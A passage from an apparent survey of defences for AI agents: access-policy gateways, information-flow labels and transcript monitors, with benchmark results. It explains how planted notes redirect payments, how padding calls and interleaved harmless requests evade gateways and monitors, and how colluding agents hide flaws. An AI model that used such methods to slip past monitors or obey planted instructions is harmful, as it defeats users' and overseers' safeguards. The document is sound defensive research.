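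The rest were mistakes by the policy writer, which could have written a tighter rule. They made up 2% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. In some Toolathlon cases, the policy restricted the agent to the right folder but not the right file, so an attacker could change other files in that folder.

Models make such mistakes in other kinds of access policy too. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model write each policy in a single attempt. In 60% of the policies that depended on ownership, the model left out the condition that enforced it. A rule for "the assigned nurse", for example, could become a rule for every nurse. Such a policy runs without errors, so a syntax check does not catch the problem. Sapien's second pass may catch some omissions, but Tiffany and colleagues do not report how many.

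### Lost tasks, retries and delays

On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. With tool lists, they completed at most two fewer. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of an unrestricted agent's. In the smaller test with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

When Sapien caused a task to fail, it was usually because the policy relied on a wrong assumption about data the policy writer could not see. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's prompt, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another case, a yes-or-no check blocked the agent from updating a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order, while the bank's records listed it as a single payment.

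On Toolathlon, tool lists generally caused more task failures than Sapien did. A list has to permit a sensitive tool for the whole task or not at all, and the model that wrote the lists often forbade it. In one AgentDojo task, a to-do list received by email included a request for a reply. The tool list did not include send_email, so the agent failed the task. Sapien deferred the rule on sending email, then allowed the agent to email only the sender.

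When Sapien blocks a call, it reports which condition failed so that the agent can try again. On Toolathlon it blocked about two calls per task, and the agent recovered within one retry 84% of the time. Blocks were rarer on AgentDojo, with 54 in 388 runs, but they were more disruptive. An allowed call followed only 17 of them, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. If every block was a mistake, Sapien wrongly blocked calls in about 5% of harmless sessions.

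Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, this took an average of 148 seconds for a Toolathlon task, compared with 28 seconds for a tool list. The whole task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took Sapien 43 to 100 seconds, often longer than an unrestricted agent needed for the whole task. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per call.

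The agent can see its policy, which offsets part of the delay on long tasks. On Toolathlon tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they needed about 20% fewer steps with it. Tiffany and colleagues attribute this to the policy serving as a rough plan.

### Vague requests, broad tools and harmful users

A policy can only be as specific as the request. If the user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien has to allow almost anything an assistant might do with email. If the user asks for a reply to Bob and two people called Bob have written, the policy permits a reply to either, and an attacker can pose as the second Bob. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob they mean.

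In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a vague request helps an attacker. They grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent 87.5% of the time when the request left the action itself open, as with a to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests.

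Broad tools cause a similar problem. The arguments of send_money show exactly what the call will do, but a tool that runs Python accepts any program, and a simple condition cannot determine what that program will do. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed the Python tool and required Sapien's policies to specify which terminal commands the agent could use. An agent that writes software could hardly work under those restrictions, so the results provide little evidence about coding agents.

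Sapien also does not check whether the request itself is harmful, so it does not cover cases where the user is the attacker. If a user asks for a scam email, the policy will permit the agent to write it. Sapien writes a new policy for each task, so if the user in the patent example makes the three requests separately, each deletion matches its own policy. The gateway does not detect the combined harm because it keeps a history only within each task.

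### Progent's changing rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, adapts its policy during the task without using rules about sequences of calls. Each rule allows or forbids a single call based on its tool and arguments. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and can rewrite them as the agent gathers more information. For example, once the agent has looked up the name of the user's Slack account, the model can allow messages to that account only.

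If Pᵢ is the policy in force at step i, Progent works as follows:

verdictᵢ = Pᵢ(tᵢ, pᵢ), and then Pᵢ₊₁ = g(Pᵢ, tᵢ, pᵢ, rᵢ)

Each rule checks one call, but the verdict also depends on earlier results because they have shaped the policy. Progent is therefore a form of stateful inspection, with the policy as its record. Sapien updates its record with fixed code except when it fills a gap, whereas Progent uses a language model for every update, and the result rᵢ that the model reads may contain an attacker's instructions.

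To limit the danger, Progent checks each update with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules is stricter than another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other update needs approval, from a person or from a rule the user has set. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. If a planted email leads the model to permit messages to an outside address, the solver detects the expansion, and the user can refuse it.

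In live tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically. When they kept the first policy unchanged throughout the task, the rate was 2.5%. That version has no memory, so the rules written for the request provided nearly all of the protection. This fits the explanation for the tool list's good results on the same benchmark. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

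Ma and colleagues tested Progent with attacks that a model repeatedly rewrote after seeing which versions worked. These attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against a GPT-4o-mini agent using Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent also resisted attacks when the user's request didn't specify which action to take, because its policies for many such tasks allowed only tools that read data. This restriction protects the user, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out a to-do list that requires it to send something.

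AgentDojo contains few tasks that would expose this weakness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it reads. They built 60 tasks that all require this, with an average of 33 tools instead of 20. On these, an agent using Progent completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent, which they attribute to how hard it is to write accurate rules for so many tools. The built-in tool filter also lost much of its usefulness. Tiffany and colleagues did not test Sapien on AgentDyn, although Toolathlon, with its long tasks and many tools, is difficult in some of the same ways.

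The refund example also shows a gap in the solver's guarantee. The request does not name a recipient, so the first policy might allow send_money to any account. After the agent reads the transaction history, the model should restrict the payment to Dana. But a note planted in that history could mislead the model into restricting the payment to the attacker's account instead. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so Progent accepts it without anyone's approval. The solver compares only what the two policies permit, so it cannot detect whether the account number came from the bank or from the attacker's note.

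## Tracking where data came from with labels

A gateway can make the distinction that Progent's solver misses if each piece of data carries a label recording its source. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data, passes them on whenever a program copies or combines the data, and checks them where the data could cause harm. The gateway then uses the labels as its record of the session, instead of the order of calls that Praetor stores or the returned values that Tiffany and colleagues save in Sapien.

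### Labels that only become stricter

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or, if an attacker could have written it, as untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When an agent derives new data z from x and y, the gateway combines their labels:

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

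readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carla.

Two rules then determine which calls may run. The trust rule permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The reader rule permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is among the data's readers. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, an email needs to satisfy only one of these rules. So if the agent's context contains no untrusted data and the user tells it to send a private file to an outsider, the gateway allows the email, on the assumption that the user intended to share the file.

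In the planted ticket example, suppose the customer and the company's staff are allowed to read the ticket, and the gateway keeps one label for everything the model has seen. The attacker adds twenty searches of public help pages between the read and the send to get past a gateway with a short memory.

| Call | Trust afterwards | Readers afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Trusted | Anyone | |
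| read_ticket | Untrusted | Customer and staff | Allowed |
| Twenty searches of public pages | Untrusted | Customer and staff | Allowed |
| write_summary | Untrusted | Customer and staff | Allowed |
| send_email to the attacker | | | Blocked |
| send_email to the customer instead | | | Allowed |

The email to the attacker fails both rules, because untrusted text influenced it and the attacker is not a permitted reader. The reply to the customer satisfies the reader rule. The searches change nothing, since after n calls

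readers(context) = readers₁ ∩ readers₂ ∩ … ∩ readersₙ

and adding a set to an intersection can never make it larger. The result would be the same after a thousand searches, whereas Praetor forgets the ticket after a few calls. Writing the summary first does not help the attacker either, because the gateway ignores the order of the calls.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If the agent's whole context has a single label, reading one email from a stranger makes the trust rule block every payment for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues' agent, Fides, avoids this by keeping untrusted results out of the context of the model that plans the calls, so that context stays trusted. It stores each result in a variable and gives the planning model only a name, such as #read_emails_0#. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software around it fills in the text along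 with its label.

In the refund example, the planner could see the account numbers and amounts that the bank supplies, while the free-text description, which holds the attacker's note, would stay in a variable.

If the user wants to send a colleague a summary of some emails, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads the emails and writes the summary. The summary is stored in another variable and inherits the emails' labels. Instructions planted in an email can still corrupt the summary, but they cannot change the recipient.

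For some tasks, the planner must know what the data contains before it can choose the next call. Fides can then have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and show the planner only the answer. A policy may allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. The attacker still controls the answer and can cause an unwanted meeting. The planner can instead read the variable's contents directly, which makes its context untrusted from then on.

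In the Fides algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call, and the language model decides only which calls to propose and which variables to open. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which presents a label tracker called FlowSeal, criticises Fides for leaving enforcement to the model, but that does not match the published algorithm.

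CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that in CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model interprets what the tools return. The first model never sees those values. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy that checks this record.

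*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that without the policies, CaMeL still separates the two models but does not check data flows. An attacker could then supply the account number for a payment the user had requested, though they still could not add a new payment to the program.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

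| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy, one label for the context | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Policy with Fides | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy (the second row), or 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Averaged over the four settings, an unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks with either model, while Fides completed 50% with GPT-4o and 61% with o1. Completion fell most in Banking and Slack, because in over 40% of their tasks the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if an agent has to open a file and follow its payment instructions, the policy no longer allows it to make the payment after it reads the file.

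The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against Fides, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting them. Across all the designs, they excluded attempts that the gateway had stopped, but also actions that the policy permits (such as creating a calendar event without guests) and attacks that only changed the text of an answer.

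They also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

The test policy was lenient about payments. It checked whether untrusted data had influenced the decision to call send_money, but ignored the labels of the arguments. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the quarantined model can extract the account number and the agent can send the money without the planner seeing the invoice. An attacker who had changed the account number would receive the payment. Costa and colleagues' general form of the rule also checks arguments, so it would block this payment, but it would block payment of a legitimate invoice too.

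SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, applies the stricter version. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any argument is less trusted than the tool requires. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to plans that pass outside data to sensitive tools, as many ordinary requests require.

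Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons favour the unprotected agent. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before each consequential action, so a fair test should count the approvals. Their agent Prudentia, which builds on Fides, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan the policies allow. Prudentia can also ask the user to declare a piece of data trusted, which for a to-do list of ten items takes one approval instead of ten.

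| Agent on GPT-5 | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On this measure, labels reduce work but don't eliminate it, and a better model closes much of the gap. The figures hold only if people refuse every malicious request. A single approval for a whole to-do list also covers any item an attacker has added, so the user has to read the list carefully. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about 3.9 cents per banking task, ten times as much as the agent with one label for its context.

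### Letting a model assign the labels

The systems described so far use labels that people or tools supply. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to assign the labels. It protects groups of agents that divide up a job. One agent may read a credential, another rewrite it, and a third email the result, so that none of them sees the whole theft.

SafeFlow uses seven labels to describe risks. Two mark sensitive sources, such as a credential. Four mark actions that can do lasting damage: sending data out, running code, running privileged commands and destructive writes. The seventh marks text that tries to override the agents' instructions. Fixed code copies the labels along every message and handover between agents, and SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. It releases a held action only if the task needs it and its target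 is authorised.

SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate across four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7%. It wrongly flagged between 4.6% and 7.2% of harmless tasks, and added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful one. The benchmarks include harmful requests from users, which Fides and CaMeL do not cover because they treat the user as trusted.

Dai and colleagues also tested how much the carried labels contribute by letting only three of the seven pass from one agent to another. The attack success rate rose to 22.8%, even though the checks on individual actions were unchanged. This is more direct evidence that session state helps than most comparisons in this field provide, because little else changed between the two versions.

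The weakness is that a model can mislabel a request. Attacks designed to hide the evidence, for example by disguising a tool's target, succeeded 22.7% of the time on average. The rate reached 32.3% with one set of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training.

*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenWall, a system for assistants with lasting memory. TokenWall inspects each piece of text just before it reaches a sensitive destination, such as the agent's memory, a tool's arguments or an outside address. The inspector receives the text, its source, its destination, and facts such as the source's trust level and the user's stated wishes. Simple rules stop the obvious cases. A small model on the user's machine checks the rest and passes difficult ones to a larger model. TokenWall can allow the text, remove the dangerous part, ask the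 user or block the transfer.

Of 88 attacks, 11 (12.5%) succeeded against TokenWall, compared with 14.7% against the best competing defence, a difference of two cases. TokenWall had clearer advantages in speed, taking 16.9 seconds per attack case instead of 64.3, and in convenience, requesting human help in 33.0% of attack cases instead of 69.3%. It let 37 of 38 harmless cases through without requesting human help, with an average delay of 0.69 seconds.

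TokenWall checks one transfer at a time, so it accounts for earlier events only to the extent that the facts supplied with the text reflect them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on this information. For example, if an agent copies a stranger's instructions into its notes, a later check needs a record that they came from the stranger, not just from the notes.

### When everything carries a restriction

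Labels that can only become stricter will eventually restrict almost everything, a problem called label creep. Suppose each item an agent reads has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted. After 20 items, the chance that a shared context is still trusted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Much of this restriction is unnecessary, because a model does not use everything it reads. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in open-source programs and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow a variable through the code, but a language model has no such code to follow, so the safe assumption is that every input affects every output.

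Sightline uses a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, to estimate which inputs the model used. Xu and colleagues proved that a model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use, and that text it barely attends to can still decide the answer, so low attention alone can't justify removing a label. Sightline learns from examples which patterns indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of true connections on average.

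On recorded AgentDojo sessions, with that share set at 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. None of the 34 attack calls got past a rule against untrusted data. By the calculation used earlier for Praetor's 14 trials, the true rate of attack calls getting past the rule could still be as high as about 10%, if the calls were independent. The attacks were also not written to fool Sightline. Wrongly removing a label is worse than keeping an unnecessary one, and an attacker could cause such a removal by finding wording that influences a model while appearing unused.

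The opposite error is for a label to disappear while the data is still in use. Dai and colleagues describe failures in which SafeFlow had no record of a handover between two agents, so it could not connect a sensitive read to an outgoing message. Labels can also be lost when data is saved. SPA stores each result's label with the result and restores it when a later request uses the data, and a summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted however often a model rewrites it.

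Information can also escape through the agent's choices. If an agent posts one public message when a secret figure is high and another when it is low, a reader can infer something about the figure even though neither message contains it. SPA also labels actions by the data that decided whether they would run. Fides tracks only direct copying, because Costa and colleagues judged that the stricter approach would rule out nearly every public action after the agent had read something private.

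### Labels and exceptions set by hand

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may receive. Costa and colleagues assigned a policy to each of 27 tools for AgentDojo's four simulated settings. They assumed that an email's only readers were its sender and recipients, although someone might have shared it more widely. CaMeL's policies can express finer distinctions, but Girrens and Wang point out that its security then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

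*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the question of how finely to label data. A web page might contain both a company's documentation and a stranger's comment, and a single label for the page would not distinguish them. The paper also notes that agents often have good reason to follow outside instructions, such as when a programming agent reads a manual. It suggests that a digital signature from a known author could justify a less restrictive label, but a signature only proves who wrote the text.

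More labels can improve protection, but they can also raise false positives and require more rules. When Dai and colleagues expanded SafeFlow's set from 7 labels to 14, the attack success rate fell from 12.7% to 8.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 5.9% to 7.4%. The new labels covered specific dangers, such as financial transfers and changes to access rights, and each needed its own rule before the agents started work.

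### Harm without a leak

The reader rule doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file, because deletion sends no data to anyone. Fides applies only the trust rule to its deletion tools. That rule blocks a deletion influenced by a planted email, but not one the user orders.

In the patent example, the agent compresses a document and then deletes the original and all ZIP files. The instructions come from the user, the files are the user's own, and nothing leaves the machine, so the labels permit every call. Labels also don't track how many times an action is repeated, so they would permit the tenth adjustment of a heating system if they permitted the first.

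SafeFlow treats a destructive write as dangerous in itself, so it would hold back the final deletion while it checked whether the task needs it and whether the target is authorised. Both checks could well pass, since the user owns the ZIP files and asked for more disk space. Only the record of earlier calls, not the labels, shows that one of those files is the last copy of the document.

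## Monitors that read the whole transcript

A language model that reads the patent example's calls in order may detect that the last one destroys the document, even if nobody has written a rule about copies. A transcript monitor uses this ability to score how suspicious the transcript is as the agent works, and the gateway blocks the next call if the score is too high.

### What the monitor sees, when it scores and what it judges

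Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices. The view is the part of the trace that the monitor sees, and the cadence is the set of messages at which it gives a score. The third choice is the question it has to answer. If V selects the view and f does the scoring, the score at message t is

σₜ = f(V(m₁, …, mₜ))

The monitor raises its first flag at the first scored message where σₜ reaches a threshold θ. A per-call filter is the special case where V keeps only the latest message.

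A content-framed monitor evaluates the words in the conversation, for example by rating how malicious the tasks are as a whole. An action-framed monitor evaluates what the agent is doing now and uses the rest of the conversation only as context. In the planted ticket example, a content-framed monitor may raise a flag as soon as the attacker's instructions appear, even if the agent then ignores them. An action-framed monitor should raise a flag only when the agent tries to send the email.

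How often a monitor scores the transcript limits how early or late it can raise a flag. A monitor that scores only the user's requests and the tools' results cannot flag the agent's own call.

### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 traces to compare these choices. It has 582 harmful decompositions, 583 harmless series of requests, and 582 harmful decompositions with harmless requests mixed in. In another 1,644 traces, the agent starts on a harmful series and then refuses to continue. The remaining 2,828 traces contain prompt injections from AgentDojo. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the other 947, which count as harmless.

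The requests and attacks come from earlier datasets, but Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the rest of each trace, including the tool results, and no tools ran. Generating the traces this way made it possible to produce many matched cases, but results on invented tool output may not carry over to real systems.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were language models with different prompts, and three used guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The main measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace gets a higher top score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

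The table shows five configurations that used Gemma 4 as the monitor. "Caught" is the share of harmful traces flagged at a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: caught | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Whole history; overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
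| Whole history; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes picked from the history; the agent's conduct | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| User and tool text only; overall intent | 0.945 | 94.4% | 0.511 | No usable threshold |

The two monitors that judge overall intent are content-framed. They do well on decomposition, where the user's requests reveal the goal, but are close to chance on injection. Every injection trace contains the attacker's instruction, whether the agent obeyed it or ignored it, so the words alone hardly distinguish harmful traces from harmless ones. The monitor in the second row gave the top score to 63% of the harmless injection traces, so it would have flagged at least that many at any threshold that allowed it to flag anything.

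Guard models have a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on decomposition but 0.80 on injection, and Qwen3Guard's AUC was 0.90 on decomposition but 0.63 on injection. These models detect categories of harmful content, and none of the categories covers an agent following instructions its user never gave.

### How much history helps

History helps against both attacks, provided the monitor judges the agent's action. The first and third rows of the table give the clearest comparison because both monitors judge the action and score the same messages. With the whole history, the share of missed attacks fell from about 22% to 6% on decomposition and from 18.5% to 0.3% on injection. The large gain on injection makes sense because an email to a stranger may look normal until the monitor compares it with the user's request. When the monitor was asked to judge something other than the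 action, however, history made injection harder to detect than it was without history.

The gain from the history depends on the monitoring model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the history raised the catch rate from 67.0% to 97.3% on injection, but only from 90.0% to 96.1% on decomposition. Mistral Small's catch rate rose from 35.0% to 94.9% on decomposition but barely changed on injection. The smallest model tested, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, caught fewer injections with the history (46.3%) than without it (59.1%).

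The memoryless monitor still caught 78.4% of the decompositions, probably because many of them include a step that is harmful in itself, such as logging in with a stolen password. The agent took such a step before it reached the final goal in about 60% of the harmful traces with a labelled starting point. An attacker who used only steps that are harmless in themselves would probably widen the gap between the two kinds of monitor.

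### Harmless requests in between

The decomposed requests come from DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025. They also proposed a sequential monitor. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that the user's goal is harmful, and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report tests of ten models in this role. A small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning did better than large reasoning models at a fraction of the cost.

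Chen, Joshi and colleagues also found that harmless requests placed between the harmful ones made the attack harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested this on their own monitors, adding a harmless request between harmful ones with a probability of one half at each gap. The average harmful trace grew from 30 to 42 messages, and the share of attacks caught fell by only one to five percentage points for every Gemma monitor. A monitor that reads the whole transcript still has the earlier steps in its input, while Praetor's window of three drops them. The test added at most one harmless request per gap, so it doesn't show the effect of adding fifty.

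Pramod and colleagues also ran nine versions of the sequential monitor's prompts, extended to read tool results as well as requests. The four versions with worked examples gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless decomposition traces, so none had a usable threshold at the 10% limit. On injection, all nine had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59 with Gemma, so prompts tuned for decomposition attacks did little better than chance.

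DecomposedHarm counts a flag as correct if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flags the first request therefore gets full credit, even when that request is an ordinary web search.

### The harm window

To measure timing more strictly, Pramod and colleagues defined a harm window. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and closes at X, the tool call that carries out the final goal. A first flag at message t is timely if

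E ≤ t ≤ X

The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition but only 2 for injection, where the agent usually announces the planted task and immediately performs it.

In one 72-message trace from the benchmark, the user wants to steal a company's financial data and splits the job into requests, with unrelated ones in between.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
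| 14 | Drafts an email that asks employees for their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to employees | Timely |
| 32 | Sends it | Timely |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies and saves the passwords | Timely |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Announces that it will email the findings to the attacker | Timely |
| 68 | Sends them | Timely |
| 71 | Reports that the task is complete | Late |

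A flag at message 71 correctly identifies the attack and could help an investigator, but it comes too late for the gateway to block anything. Any measure based only on whether a trace was flagged would score this monitor the same as one that stopped the agent at message 25.

Even a timely flag can come after serious harm. If the monitor first flags the session at message 67, the gateway can still protect the financial data, but the employees have already given away their passwords. The flag at message 68 is useful only if the gateway holds the call until the monitor returns its result.

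### Early, timely and late flags

The next table shows where Gemma 4, again the monitor, first raised a flag in harmful decompositions. Pramod and colleagues fixed each threshold beforehand on a separate set of harmless traces.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Early | Timely | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; action | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole history; overall intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
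| Whole history; latest action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Quotes from the history; conduct | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

On this strict measure, the memoryless monitor was better timed than the one that judged each action with the whole history. The order reversed when the researchers chose the thresholds afterwards to give the best timing, with 43.3% timely flags for the monitor with history, 33.4% for the memoryless one and 49.5% for the quotes monitor. Choosing thresholds this way inflated the timely share by about 12 percentage points on average. On injection, the monitor with history was timely in 94.0% of cases even with a threshold fixed beforehand.

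Almost none of the flags were late, so the main timing problem on this benchmark is that monitors flag too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags to find out why. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, which means the labels were late, and one had no good reason. The content-framed monitor also often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which was one message too early to receive credit.

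For a gateway, an early flag on an attack still prevents the harm. If early and timely flags both count, the quotes monitor flagged 89.8% of the decompositions before the goal was complete, compared with 76.9% for the memoryless monitor. Both flagged 8% to 9% of harmless traces, so the comparison is fair. By this measure, history clearly helps with blocking. The boundary between early and timely is also uncertain. A language model labelled where each window opens, and a second model chose the same message in only 27 of 40 traces.

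Early flags are a problem when the agent would have refused anyway. Pramod and colleagues changed the endings of harmful decompositions so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Content-framed monitors that saw the whole history flagged 82% to 99% of these traces on nine of the ten models tested, and they usually rated the refusal as highly suspicious. Monitors that judged the agent's action rarely flagged the refusal, but most still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces because of the preparatory steps before it.

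An early flag can also be a false alarm that happens to fall in a harmful session. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent traces, which marks the exact step where an agent first breaks its instructions. A detector with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful traces, but only 23% of those flags came at the harmful step or within the next three steps, about what random timing would achieve. More than three-quarters came earlier, on harmless code. A detector that judged meaning put 89% of its flags in the right place.

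Their measure accepts later flags than the harm window does, giving credit for a flag up to three steps after the violation. That may be soon enough to stop an agent mining cryptocurrency, but if the violation is sending an email that contains a password, a flag even one step later is too late.

### A memoryless monitor beside other defences

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on groups of agents that work together. Its memoryless monitor scores each message or tool call on its own, from 0 to 1, and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or higher. A second monitor, the guardian, also reads everything the same agent has produced so far. Both use GPT-5 Nano, a small model. *ORBIT* compared the two monitors with a warning in the agent's instructions and with a design in which a separate model summarises all tool results before the agent sees them.

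The table shows attack success rates. In the first column, a user asks for something harmful. In the second, an attacker controls one coding agent, which hides security flaws in its work. In the third, two coding agents work together to hide them.

| Defence | Harmful browser tasks | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Warning in the instructions | 7% | 64% | 40% |
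| Memoryless monitor | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with history | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Summaries of tool results | 9% | 48% | 24% |

The memoryless monitor did as well as the guardian against the compromised agent. A single edit that inserts a dangerous command into a program is suspicious on its own, so the history added little. Neither monitor had a measurable effect on the colluding pair, whose individual edits could look harmless. The guardian keeps a separate record for each agent and never reads the two halves of the attack together, so its failure is not strong evidence against using history. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the differences in the last column could all be due to chance.

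The memoryless monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless coding tasks, but the agents tried another way and their results were not measurably worse. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced wrongly blocked actions from 27 to 3 but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%. The attacks followed fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to the monitor would probably do better.

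### What arguments and results add

A monitor can be an ordinary classifier instead of a language model. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained such classifiers on sessions from agents that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which someone had changed the tools' inputs, their results or both.

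One version of the detector received little more than each tool's name and the length of its result, and its AUC was 0.64. A second version also received numerical summaries of the meaning of each call's arguments and result, which raised the AUC to 0.917. The attacks mostly changed the contents of the calls rather than which tools the agent called, so the tool names contained little evidence of them.

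The order of the calls added little here. Both versions represented a session as a network of linked calls, but a simpler classifier that discarded the links and pooled the contents of all the calls reached 0.975. Few of these attacks needed an unusual order, so order may still help to detect others. The result fits the finding that most of Praetor's protection came from its limits on arguments.

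The hardest attacks to detect changed only an argument, for example by replacing one file path with another. In one test, the detector caught 37% of the 57 attacks of this kind, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and results. An ordinary path can still be wrong for the task, and the detector had no record of what the user wanted.

The high AUCs may overstate how well the classifiers detect attacks. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the classifiers may partly have learned that model's style. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUC was 0.784. The results also depend on how researchers divide the data. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the AUC of the version with tool names rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it could memorise which tools each task used.

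The detector needs the complete session to reach a verdict, so every flag comes too late to prevent harm done during that session. Zavrak intends it for audits and investigations. To block calls, a gateway would need a version that works on partial sessions.

### The cost of rereading

A memoryless monitor reads each message once. A monitor with the whole history rereads everything each time it gives a score. If a session has N messages of about ℓ tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and the monitor scores every message, the two read

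Nℓ and ℓN(N + 1)/2

tokens respectively. The ratio is (N + 1)/2, or about 15 for a session of 30 messages and 36 for the phishing trace with its 72. Scoring only the agent's messages reduces the cost, but it still grows roughly with the square of the session's length.

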